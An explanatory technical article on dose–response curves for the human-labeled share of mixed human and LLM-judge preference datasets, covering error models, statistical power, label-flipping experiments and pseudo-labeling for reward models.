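# Dose–response curves for the human-labeled share of mixed preference datasets

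## What is varied and what is measured in these experiments?

Developers fine-tune language models on preference data, which consists of judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Either people or another language model with suitable instructions can make these judgments. Machine judgments are much cheaper. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) puts their cost at less than a tenth of the human price, and *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of about 1 to 130. A developer who mixes the two has to decide how many human labels to pay for. A few experiments bear on that decision by varying the amount of human labeling and measuring how good the trained model is.

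In pharmacology, a dose–response curve plots a drug's effect against its dose, which lets the reader find the dose at which more of the drug stops helping. Here the dose is the share of labels that come from humans. The term wrongly suggests that a dataset with a zero dose has no labels, when a language model can have labeled every pair.

### Preference pairs and the models they train

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. Annotators often give finer ratings (early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale), but according to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

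Human labels are noisy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four texts. On sentiment and summarization tasks, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and with their hired labelers 38% to 46% of the time. Human preference data is also collected in different ways. Among the datasets that Banerjee and colleagues use, HelpSteer3 contains preferences from annotators who followed written guidelines, while Stanford Human Preferences contains preferences inferred from the scores of Reddit comments.

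To learn from such comparisons one needs a rule that connects them to scores. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and sets the probability that y₁ beats y₂ at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing.

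A reward model is a language model with an output layer that produces one number, the score r. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The loss has no term for who supplied the label. Pooling means training on human and machine labels together as if they were equally reliable, which fits the scores to a blend of the two sources. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes machine labeling statistically as replacing the human probability of preferring y₁ with a proxy that may be biased. Reinforcement learning can then use the scores to train a second model, the policy, to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

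Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, score a response by β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen reference model, and use that score in the loss above. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The constant β controls how far the policy may move from the reference. A DPO policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, whose accuracy can also be measured. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, report that implicit reward models are generally less accurate than explicit ones.

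A judge label is a preference label from a prompted language model. Lee and colleagues build the prompt from a description of the task, sometimes a few solved examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and a cue such as "Preferred Response=". They take the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to sum to one, which gives a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4. The order of the candidates can affect the label. When they swapped the candidates, their largest judge picked the same position both times in 18% of cases and their smallest in 56%, so they run each pair in both orders and average the results. Banerjee and colleagues instead take 32 votes with the candidates in random order and keep the majority verdict. On helpfulness, an average of 92% of the votes match the majority, which is evidence that the judge is stable but not that people would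 agree with it.

The two designs also differ in how much of the human data they replace. Lee and colleagues have the judge relabel pairs that people had already labeled, so only the label changes. Banerjee and colleagues have a language model write the prompts and responses as well. Their synthetic pairs therefore also differ from the human-labeled ones in their text, so a difference in results may not come from the labels.

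### Three horizontal axes

A replacement curve keeps the number of pairs fixed and replaces judge labels with human labels. The horizontal axis is the human share f, from 0 (judge labels only) to 1 (human labels only). An addition curve keeps a set of judge-labeled or unlabeled pairs fixed and adds human labels to it, so the dataset grows along the axis. A reward model can assign its own labels (pseudo-labels) to the unlabeled pairs during training. A budget curve has money on the horizontal axis, and prices determine the number of pairs.

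The choice of axis determines which other datasets a given dataset is compared with. For example, a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 human-labeled and 9,000 judge-labeled pairs would cost about $1,392 at Banerjee and colleagues' figures for helpfulness data, which are $1.30 per human pair and $0.0102 per synthetic pair.

| Axis | Position of the dataset | Judge-only dataset it competes with |
|---|---|---|
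| Replacement | human share of 10% | 10,000 pairs |
| Addition | 1,000 human labels added | 9,000 pairs |
| Budget | $1,392, of which 93% goes to human labels | about 136,000 pairs |

Replacement and addition give nearly the same result at this point, because 1,000 more or fewer judge labels hardly matter. They differ at high human shares. Adding 9,000 human labels to 1,000 judge-labeled pairs makes the dataset ten times larger, and some of the gain would have come from adding any labels. On the budget axis, the mix is compared with a dataset almost fourteen times its size, so human labels that clearly help on the other two axes can look like a waste of money. The price difference also makes "90% human" ambiguous, since it could refer to the share of money or of pairs. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that spending 90% of the money on human data still buys about 14 synthetic pairs for every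 human one, which makes the human share of pairs about 6.5%.

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) uses both of the first two axes. Its tasks were fact verification and question answering rather than preference learning, but the contrast between the axes carries over. With the size of the training set fixed, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones did little damage on almost all of the eight datasets. Adding 200 human examples to purely synthetic data, however, improved performance on one dataset as much as adding more than 17,000 synthetic examples. Read alone, the replacement result could suggest that human data are nearly dispensable, and the addition result that they are very valuable, but the two are compatible because the first few human examples provided most of the benefit.

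### Two outcomes, and who supplies the reference labels

Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs on which the reward model gives the higher score to the response labeled as better. Guessing gives 50%. Lee and colleagues use human labels for the held-out pairs. If the labels came from a judge, accuracy would measure agreement with the judge, which would favor a reward model trained on that judge's labels. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that human test labels instead favor reward models trained on human labels, since the training and test labels then come from the same distribution. Disagreement among people also keeps the attainable accuracy well below 100%.

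Win rate measures the policy's performance as the share of prompts on which an evaluator prefers its response to a reference response shown beside it. Lee and colleagues used three human evaluators per item. Banerjee and colleagues used a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge responses to 2,048 prompts, with the human-preferred response from the test data as the reference. The two sets of win rates are not directly comparable, because a win rate depends on the reference response as much as on the policy.

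A machine evaluator may also have similar preferences to the judge that labeled the training data, which would inflate the scores of judge-trained policies. Banerjee and colleagues used different models for the two jobs. They also compared the evaluator with two of the paper's authors on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the evaluator agreed with one author 72% of the time and the other 76%, while the two authors agreed with each other 80% of the time. These rates are reassuring, but each has a standard error of about 6 points because it is based on only 50 comparisons.

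Reward model accuracy takes less work to measure than the quality of the policy, but Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy", and the two can diverge.

### The recovered gap

Raw scores from different experiments are hard to compare, so it helps to ask how much of the distance between judge-only and all-human training a given mix covers. Let A(f) be the result at human share f, on either outcome. The recovered gap is

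(A(f) − A(0)) / (A(1) − A(0)).

This measure is 0 for a model trained only on judge labels and 1 for a model trained only on human labels. It adapts the "performance gap recovered", which, according to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Burns and colleagues defined in 2023 for strong models trained on a weaker model's labels. The lower end is now the score of a model trained on judge labels instead of the weak model's own score.

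The numbers in this table are invented. The last column assumes an independent standard error of 1 point on each of the three accuracies.

| | A(0) | A(0.25) | A(1) | Recovered gap | Recovered gap if the mix scores 1 point lower | Standard error of the recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 68% | 74% | 76% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Narrow gap | 74% | 75.5% | 76% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

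Both rows give 0.75, but the figure in the second row is almost useless because the denominator would be zero if that row's all-human model scored 2 points lower.

The gap between training on human labels and training on judge labels is often small. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the all-human reward model beat the judge-only one by 8.2 points of accuracy on helpful dialogue, 5.1 on summarization and 2.4 on harmless dialogue. The resulting policies' win rates against a common baseline differed by only 1 point on helpful dialogue and 2 on summarization. Neither difference was statistically significant, so a recovered gap computed from those win rates would mean little. On harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of the judge-trained policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-trained one, so the denominator is negative and there is no gap to recover.

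Work on weak supervision has had the same problem. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the recovered-gap ratio invalid wherever the weak model outscores the supposed ceiling, and *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) uses accuracy instead because variations in the ratio gave no meaningful insight. Dividing by the gap magnifies noise even when the gap is wide. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 becomes a recovered gap of 0.421 ± 0.042. That error is about 0.009 divided by the 21-point gap, a calculation that treats both endpoints as exact. The recovered gap is best read alongside the raw scores, and best ignored when the endpoints lie within each other's error.

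### Telling a plateau from noise

A curve that flattens may have reached its limit, or the test may be too small to show the remaining rise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a right-or-wrong score as √(p(1 − p)/n), for accuracy p on n independent test items. At 75% accuracy on 2,048 test pairs that is 0.96 points, so a 95% interval reaches almost 2 points either way. The difference between two models scored on separate samples of that size is known only to within about 2.7 points. Narrowing this to plus or minus 1 point takes

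n = 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × (1.96/0.01)² ≈ 14,400 pairs for each model.

Even then, an experiment would detect a true difference of exactly 1 point only about half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes roughly 29,400 pairs each.

Scoring both models on the same pairs requires far fewer pairs, because the models tend to fail on the same hard ones. The number needed falls to about d × (1.96/0.01)², where d is the fraction of pairs that exactly one of the two models gets right. That is 7,700 pairs if d is 20% and 3,800 if d is 10%. A rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), based on comparisons between many pairs of language models, would put the number near 7,200. Wang expects less noise between similar models in controlled experiments, and models at neighboring points on a replacement curve are similar in this way.

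These figures are lower bounds on the real uncertainty. They assume independent test pairs, but preference datasets often contain several pairs built on the same post. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. The figures also leave out variation between training runs. Ziegler and colleagues found that policies trained on 5,000 and on 20,000 human labels nearly tied, at 48% to 52% on one task and 47% to 53% on another. They drew no error bars on their plot of results by label count because they had no estimate of the variation across training runs, which they believed was the largest source of variance. Banerjee and colleagues train every configuration twice and draw bars from the lower result to the higher. Two runs fall on either side of the median run only half the time, so it would be a mistake to read these bars as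 confidence intervals.

"No significant difference" between a mix and all-human training is therefore weak evidence of a plateau, because a small enough test will give that result even when the two differ. It is better to choose in advance the smallest gain worth paying for, say 1 point, and to claim a plateau only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests to compare language models.

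The saturation point is the human share or count beyond which further human labels bring no detectable gain. It depends on the sensitivity of the test as well as on the data. Suppose accuracy truly rises from 75% at a human share of 0.3 to 76% at a share of 1. An experiment with 2,048 test pairs would probably miss this gain and report saturation at 0.3, but 30,000 pairs would probably be enough to detect it.

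## What shape should the curve have?

A plateau is easier to tell from noise if we know roughly where the curve should flatten. We can derive expected shapes from a few assumptions about the judge's mistakes. These shapes are calculated rather than measured, and they all assume pooling. Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels provide a partial check.

### Label accuracy

Suppose the judge is right on a fraction a of the pairs, and people who make no errors relabel a randomly chosen fraction f of them. The share of correct labels becomes

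f + (1 − f)a,

which is a straight line. With a = 0.75, relabeling 6% of the pairs adds only 1.5 points, because the judge had already labeled three quarters of those pairs correctly. The last 6% adds as much as the first, so label accuracy has no saturation point. If a trained model levels off early, the reason must lie in how training uses the labels, and that depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

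### Random errors

Suppose the judge has the same preferences as people, but its label comes out reversed with probability e, whatever the pair contains. If people prefer response A with probability p, the judge picks A with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5).

For any e below 0.5, this is on the same side of 0.5 as p. *ROPO* (2024) proves the corresponding result for DPO, that random flips pull the learned preference toward 0.5 without changing which response is preferred. With unlimited data, a reward model trained only on judge labels would therefore rank every pair as people do, and human labels would not improve its accuracy.

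With limited data, random errors reduce precision. When people are split about evenly between two responses (p near 0.5), a small change in the difference between the responses' scores changes the judge's probability of preferring A only (1 − 2e) times as much as it changes a person's, while individual labels from the two sources are about equally random. Statistical information grows with the square of this sensitivity, so a judge label provides about (1 − 2e)² as much information as a clean label. At an error rate of e = 0.25, that is a quarter, so it takes four judge labels to match one human label. It takes more when preferences are lopsided, about nine if 90% of people prefer A.

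A few human labels then add little to a large judge-labeled set. At e = 0.25, 100,000 judge labels are worth about 25,000 human ones, and pooling them with 1,000 human labels raises that figure by 3%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an estimate that doubling one summarization dataset raised reward model accuracy by 1.1%. If that means percentage points, the extra 1,000 labels would add about 0.05 points, too little for any realistic test set to detect. Replacing all 100,000 judge labels with human ones would be equivalent to doubling the dataset twice, which would add 2.2 points.

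The replacement curve between those endpoints bends only slightly. The average label in the pool has f + (1 − f)(1 − 2e) of a clean label's sensitivity, so the effective size of a dataset of N pairs is N times the square of that fraction. If each doubling of effective size brings the same gain, the recovered gap at e = 0.25 is log₂(1 + f), which is 0.32 at a human share of 0.25 and 0.58 at 0.5. Giving judge labels less weight than human ones would increase the effective size by at most an eighth in this example. But *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) finds that choosing the weights well is crucial in more general mixtures of real and surrogate data.

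### Experiments with random flips

Several experiments flip a fraction of preference labels at random and retrain. If the judge makes random errors at rate e, a human share f corresponds to a flip rate of (1 − f)e, so at e = 0.25 the replacement curve covers flip rates from 25% down to zero.

Reward model accuracy changes slowly in that range. Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four preference datasets, trained reward models from four base models, and concluded that performance holds up until 30–40% of labels are wrong. That reading is generous because the models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy at 30% flips, and a model that falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost a third of its lead over guessing. Wu (2026) ran a similar test in *Aligning to Illusions* on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points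 at 10% flips. One of the two models was still above 61% at 30% flips and fell to chance only at 50%.

Accuracy is insensitive because it depends only on which response scores higher. Shen and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5 as flips increased, consistent with the derivation. Wu found that the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses halved at 16% flips in the smaller model and at 33% in the larger. A perfect fit to the flipped labels would halve the difference at 25% for near-even pairs and earlier for lopsided ones. The larger model's 33% is above that range, so the derivation describes the direction of the effect better than its size.

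The smaller differences can matter once a policy trains on the scores. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a policy had a win rate of 74.3% when its reward model was trained on clean labels, but 48.7% when 30% of the labels were randomly flipped. Random errors can therefore harm the policy even if they don't reduce ranking accuracy.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) covers the extreme case of a judge that labels at random, by replacing up to 100% of the labels with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with 25% random labels, 75.7% with 50%, 72.2% with 75% and 53.2% with 100%. In reverse order, these results show the effect of replacing random labels with real ones, and the first quarter of real labels added 19 of the 31 points gained in total. A curve can therefore rise steeply and then level off even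 when errors are purely random, if the judge is bad enough.

When random errors make more than half of the labels wrong, training on them favors the wrong answer. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) proves that in binary classification with unlimited, unfiltered data, accuracy drops abruptly from 100% to 0% at an error rate of 50%. *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (2024) shows that accuracy instead declines smoothly when the data are finite and high-dimensional.

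### Systematic errors and the flipping threshold

A judge that favors long answers makes the same mistake on every similar pair, so further judge labels do not average it out. Let people prefer A with probability g and the judge with probability h. Pooled training on many such pairs teaches a preference for A of

fg + (1 − f)h.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for raters whose condition shifts their judgments, and argues that reward models absorb such shifts. If g is above 0.5 and h below it, the learned preference moves to the human side only when f exceeds

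(0.5 − h)/(g − h).

With g = 0.7 and h = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6, so replacing half of the judge labels with human labels would still leave the model ranking these pairs in the wrong order. With g = 0.9 and h = 0.4, the threshold is only 0.2, because people are nearly unanimous and the judge is almost undecided. The threshold is at most 0.5 when people agree completely and approaches 1 as they become evenly split.

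The curve's shape also depends on the form of the judge labels. Soft labels, which Lee and colleagues use, preserve h. Taking the majority of 32 votes, as Banerjee and colleagues do, pushes h further from 0.5. If the votes are independent and ties break at random, the final label is A only about 13% of the time when h = 0.4, and the threshold in the second case rises from 0.2 to 0.48.

Adding judge labels can also do harm, which does not happen when errors are random. With 1,000 human labels on pairs of the first kind, adding more than 667 judge labels on similar pairs reverses the learned preference; for pairs of the second kind, the threshold is 4,000. The formula does not apply to methods that use a small human-labeled set to correct the judge's bias, such as the debiased training in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026).

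A replacement curve combines the thresholds of many pairs. Pairs on which the judge agrees with people stay correct at every f, and each disputed pair becomes correct once f passes its threshold. The recovered gap at f is therefore the fraction of disputed pairs with thresholds below f. In the invented dataset behind the last column of this table, the judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs, another 5% have a threshold of 0.2, and the remaining 20% have a threshold of 0.6.

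| Human share | Correct labels (a = 0.75) | Random errors (e = 0.25): human labels that 10,000 pooled pairs are worth | Systematic errors: pairs ranked as most people would rank them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 2,500 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 77.5% | 3,000 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 3,900 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 5,600 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 93.8% | 7,700 | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 10,000 | 100% |

A real dataset would have many small steps, which would blur into a curve. If most thresholds lie close together, the curve is flat at first, steep around those thresholds, and flat again after the last one. In this example, a researcher who stopped at a human share of 0.5 would report saturation at 0.2 and miss most of the gain.

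However, thresholds need not cluster. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward is a weighted sum of 20 normally distributed features and a biased teacher uses somewhat different weights. If such a teacher disagrees with people on 25% of pairs, both are equally decisive and data is unlimited, the recovered gap is 0.24, 0.50 and 0.76 at human shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These figures were calculated for this kind of set-up and are not results from *ABC-Align*. They form almost a straight line, which suggests that a flat start requires a judge whose errors are concentrated in particular kinds of pairs.

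### Experiments with systematic errors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which introduced the recovered-gap measure, compares systematic and random errors most directly, although it uses classification labels. Its students were linear classifiers trained on a language model's internal representation of science questions. When the labels came from a weaker classifier that used only some of the features, the student could reproduce that classifier's errors and was barely more accurate. When the labels were equally accurate but the errors were random, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. When random errors were added to the weaker classifier's labels, the student was about as accurate as that classifier, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different curves.

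Preference data show the same contrast. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) trained a model with DPO on HH-RLHF with labels flipped either at random or according to response length. The length-based flips created a bias toward short answers.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random flips | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
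| Accuracy, length-based flips | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

The scores do not fall steadily, so differences of 1 or 2 points mean little. But the gap of more than 10 points at a 10% flip rate is hard to explain by chance. The length-based drop there is also slightly larger than a complete reversal of 10% of the pairs could cause, so the bias probably spread to pairs whose labels were intact.

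Wu also found signs of such spreading. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences changed the smaller model's ranking on 40% of test pairs, while swapping the 30% with the largest differences changed 23%. If each pair had its own independent threshold, both figures should be near 30%. Errors on pairs with close scores did more damage than their number suggests, which is a problem if judges mostly make errors of this kind.

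These experiments corrupt labels rather than mix two sources with different preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) comes closer to testing the threshold because it varies the ratio of two user groups that want different things. A single reward model fit the majority's preferences but not the minority's. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) used DPO to train on contradictory labels for the same responses. The score margins for the majority's choices rose, while those for the minority's choices stayed negative and fell further. Both results are consistent with the larger group's preferences winning, but neither shows how large the human share must be to override a judge's preferences.

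### What the derivations leave out

People make errors too. Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates of 73% to 76% for human preference labels. If each pair has a right answer and annotators err independently, 73% agreement means each annotator is right about 84% of the time. Replacing the labels of a judge with a = 0.75 with human ones on 6% of the pairs then adds 0.5 points instead of 1.5, and the line slopes downward if the judge is more accurate than a single annotator. Human labels were even less accurate on two robot-control tasks in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), where they contradicted the true reward 55% and 60% of the time.

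Noise in the human test labels also flattens the measured curve. When the model's ranking of a pair with g = 0.7 becomes correct, its expected accuracy on a single human label rises only from 30% to 70%. In the invented dataset, the measured gain would be 12 points, although the model corrects 25% of the pairs. For a given judge preference, the thresholds are highest on near-even pairs, and correcting those pairs adds the least to measured accuracy. A curve can therefore look saturated while the model's rankings of near-even pairs are still changing.

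The threshold formula also assumes that the reward model can represent everything the labels contain. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a linear student trained with squared loss inherits only the errors it can represent. In one of their examples, labels with the same average error give the student a loss of 3 or 6, depending on where the errors lie. A systematic error that the reward model cannot represent will therefore behave more like noise, and the same judge can produce different curves for different reward models.

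Finally, the derivations assume that people relabel a random sample. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that a judge's deviations from human preferences can cancel out across a representative set of pairs but may no longer cancel when a selection rule picks the pairs. The fitted reward can then move away from what people want even though the judge has not changed.

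## What happens when the human-labeled examples are chosen at random?

A developer who cannot pay people to label everything can have them label a random subset. Ashok and May ran the clearest experiment that varies the size of that subset. It traces a replacement curve, but for fact verification and question answering rather than preferences. Most of the preference experiments start from a small labeled set and add cheap labels to it, so they are more relevant to addition curves.

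### A replacement curve from question answering

Ashok and May used eight datasets in which each example is based on a passage of evidence. In four of them (FEVER, SciFact, WANLI and FACTIFY), the task is to decide whether the passage supports a claim. In the other four (CoQA, FairyTaleQA, QAConv and ROPES), the task is to answer a question about the passage. For each original example, GPT-3.5-Turbo generated a synthetic one from the same passage. Ashok and May then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on training sets of constant size with different proportions of original and synthetic examples, and tested it on the original test examples.

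The table gives the question-answering results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the reference answer.

| Human share | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 18.2 | 44.5 | 46.4 | 38.7 | 44.1 | 47.9 |
| FairyTaleQA | 30.1 | 38.1 | 39.7 | 39.2 | 40.0 | 39.3 |
| QAConv | 30.2 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 33.1 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
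| ROPES | 62.1 | 71.0 | 67.4 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 67.0 |

At a human share of 10%, the recovered gap is 0.89 on CoQA, 0.87 on FairyTaleQA and 0.94 on QAConv. On ROPES it is 1.82, because the model with 10% human data beat the model with only human data by 4 points. The 50% mix on ROPES scored 8 points below the 10% mix, which is hard to attribute to the extra human data. The plateau is therefore flat only to within several points.

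Ashok and May looked more closely at the steep end of the curve by testing human shares of 0%, 2.5% and 5% in training sets of 5,000 examples (500 for SciFact). They ran each question-answering configuration three times. The first 125 human examples raised BLEU in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.1 points on QAConv, 8.6 on FairyTaleQA, 9.9 on ROPES and 19.3 on CoQA. The next 125 raised it in seven comparisons and lowered it in five. Including 75 human examples in a training set of 3,000 still helped on every dataset, but including 25 in a set of 1,000 helped less reliably.

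The pattern held across different fine-tuned models, model sizes and generators, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also appeared in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, although the steep drop began at a different share in each language.

### Human text as well as human labels

GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic claims, questions and answers in these experiments, so human and synthetic examples differ in their text as well as their labels. The synthetic questions were longer, and the synthetic text overall copied more wording from the passage, while people mostly asked about the beginning of the passage. When people relabel existing preference pairs, the text stays the same.

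That matters for the analogy, because relabeling alone could hardly produce such an early jump. Under the threshold formula for pooled training, a human share of 2.5% can correct a preference only if the judge is almost undecided. If 90% of people prefer response A, the judge must already choose A about 49% of the time. So 125 human examples cannot outweigh 4,875 consistently wrong ones on similar inputs. The human examples more likely taught the model something the synthetic ones didn't settle, or taught it to treat human-written inputs differently.

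Answer length may be one such thing. When the human share on CoQA rose from 0% to 10%, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 13.6% to 36.2%. But one of two looser measures, which check whether one answer contains the other, stayed at 58.2%. A model that answers correctly but in too many words would produce this pattern, and the synthetic answers did tend to be longer than the human ones. Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because every measure improved on ROPES.

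An out-of-domain test gave a different curve. Ashok and May trained on two fact-verification datasets and tested on a third, in all three combinations. Accuracy was 6 to 7 points higher with all-human training than with all-synthetic training. Human shares of 25%, 50% and 75% recovered on average 0.26, 0.49 and 0.65 of that gap, with no sign of an early plateau. They tested no shares between 0% and 25%, but a large early jump would be visible at 25% unless accuracy then fell. They suggest that a few human examples have an outsized effect only when they come from the same domain as the test. Similarly, a preference experiment whose training and test labels come from the same annotators could make a few human labels look more valuable than they would be elsewhere.

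"Human" also means different things across these datasets. For WANLI, GPT-3 composed examples, and people then revised and labeled them. That is closer to preference data, where people usually judge machine-written responses. Even the all-synthetic condition used some human data, because each request to GPT-3.5 included three examples from the human training set.

### The exchange rate

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match 200 human ones. They fitted the curve

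score = a₀ + a₁ log(number of synthetic examples)

to purely synthetic training sets of various sizes. They then added 200 human examples to such sets and solved the equation for the number of synthetic examples that would give the same score.

| Dataset | Median synthetic equivalent of 200 human examples | Per human example |
|---|---|---|
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 185 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 |
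| FEVER | 237 | 1 |

These figures are rough because inverting a logarithmic curve turns a small error in the score into a large error in the count. If each doubling of the data adds 1 point, an error of 1 point doubles or halves the estimate. The mean for FairyTaleQA is 281,951, which Ashok and May do not take literally. FEVER's figure is low because performance had already saturated, so extra data of either kind added little.

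For WANLI, the paper gives a break-even price ratio of 73, but inverts the ratio in the sentence that reports it. A human example is the better purchase if it costs less than 73 synthetic ones. The figures are for the first 200 human examples, and the flat part of the replacement curve suggests that later ones are worth much less.

### Pseudo-labels

Judge labels come from a separate language model, so buying more human labels doesn't change their errors. Pseudo-labels come from the reward model being trained, which learned to label from the human-labeled pairs. More human labels therefore improve the pseudo-labels, but also leave less for the reward model to learn from them. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

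In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a reward model on a labeled subset, use it to label the remaining pairs, and train it again on both. The model takes the two responses together and gives the probability that each is better. Training on all of its own predictions would only reinforce them, so they apply a confidence threshold of 0.8. If the model gives response A a probability of 0.9, the pair is added to the training set with the label A. If it gives A only 0.6, the pair is left out for that round. They run the cycle three times, and more pairs can pass the threshold as the model's confidence grows.

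Discarding low-confidence pseudo-labels helps only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. When a model is well calibrated, predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8 are right at least 80% of the time. But the pairs that remain are the ones that are easy for the model, so their pseudo-labels provide little information about pairs whose two responses are close in quality.

The gains on RewardBench were large:

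| Model | Share of pairs labeled | Labeled pairs only | With pseudo-labels | All pairs labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 1/4 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1/16 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Pseudo-labels closed 76% of the gap between partial and full labeling for Gemma and 88% for Llama. These figures probably overstate the benefit of pseudo-labels, because each round also trains on the labeled pairs again, so the final model has trained on those pairs more than the baseline has. The Gemma baseline was also unusually weak, ranking only 31% of the safety pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

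He and colleagues also varied the labeled share for Gemma from one sixteenth to the whole dataset, with a single round of pseudo-labeling. Accuracy rose with the labeled share, and with half of the pairs labeled it nearly matched full labeling. This is close to a replacement curve, with filtered pseudo-labels instead of judge labels, and it levels off at a share of about 0.5. Llama, the larger model, needed fewer labels. The researchers report that training it on a quarter of the labels tended to leave little room for gains from unlabeled data, so they gave it only a sixteenth. The benefit of pseudo-labels therefore shrinks as the labeled set grows, and it seems to disappear at a smaller labeled share in the stronger model.

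Some of the "ground-truth" labels came from language models, so these are not strictly human shares. The dataset combines about 700,000 pairs from eight sources, including UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4's ratings.

### Pseudo-labels for individual users

The labeled sets are much smaller when a reward model has to learn each person's preferences separately. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the model 25 to 200 labeled pairs per user in the main training set, along with a shared pool of unlabeled responses. In the experiments with Reddit summaries, the pool contains about 150,000 responses.

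Each PerSPL pseudo-label marks a single response as good or bad for a particular user, so scores must be comparable across prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss does not ensure this, because adding a constant to both scores in a pair leaves the loss unchanged. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each labeled pair toward zero. It then estimates, for each user, how likely a response with a given score is to be preferred, and keeps only confident pseudo-labels.

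Pseudo-labels helped only when training included the penalty. In the four settings Xu and colleagues tested, adding pseudo-labels raised accuracy for the users in the main training set by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty, but lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points without it.

On Reddit summaries, where real people supplied the preferences, the gain was 1.3 points with 100 labeled pairs per user and 1.8 points with 150. Accuracy varied by about 1 point between runs, so the difference is too small to establish whether the gain grows or shrinks with more labels. For new users, who supplied 50 pairs each after the main training, the gain was 0.6 points in the 100-pair setting and zero in the 150-pair setting.

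A wider sweep used HelpSteer2, with simulated users who weight human ratings of helpfulness, correctness and other qualities differently. PerSPL's lead over MRM, the strongest competing method, stayed between 0.8 and 1.1 points at 50, 100 and 200 labeled pairs per user. For new users, the lead grew from 0.8 to 1.3 points as their labeled pairs increased from 10 to 50. These leads don't isolate the value of the pseudo-labels, because the two methods differ in other ways. When Xu and colleagues flipped half of the labels at random, leaving no information in them, PerSPL led by 6.7 points.

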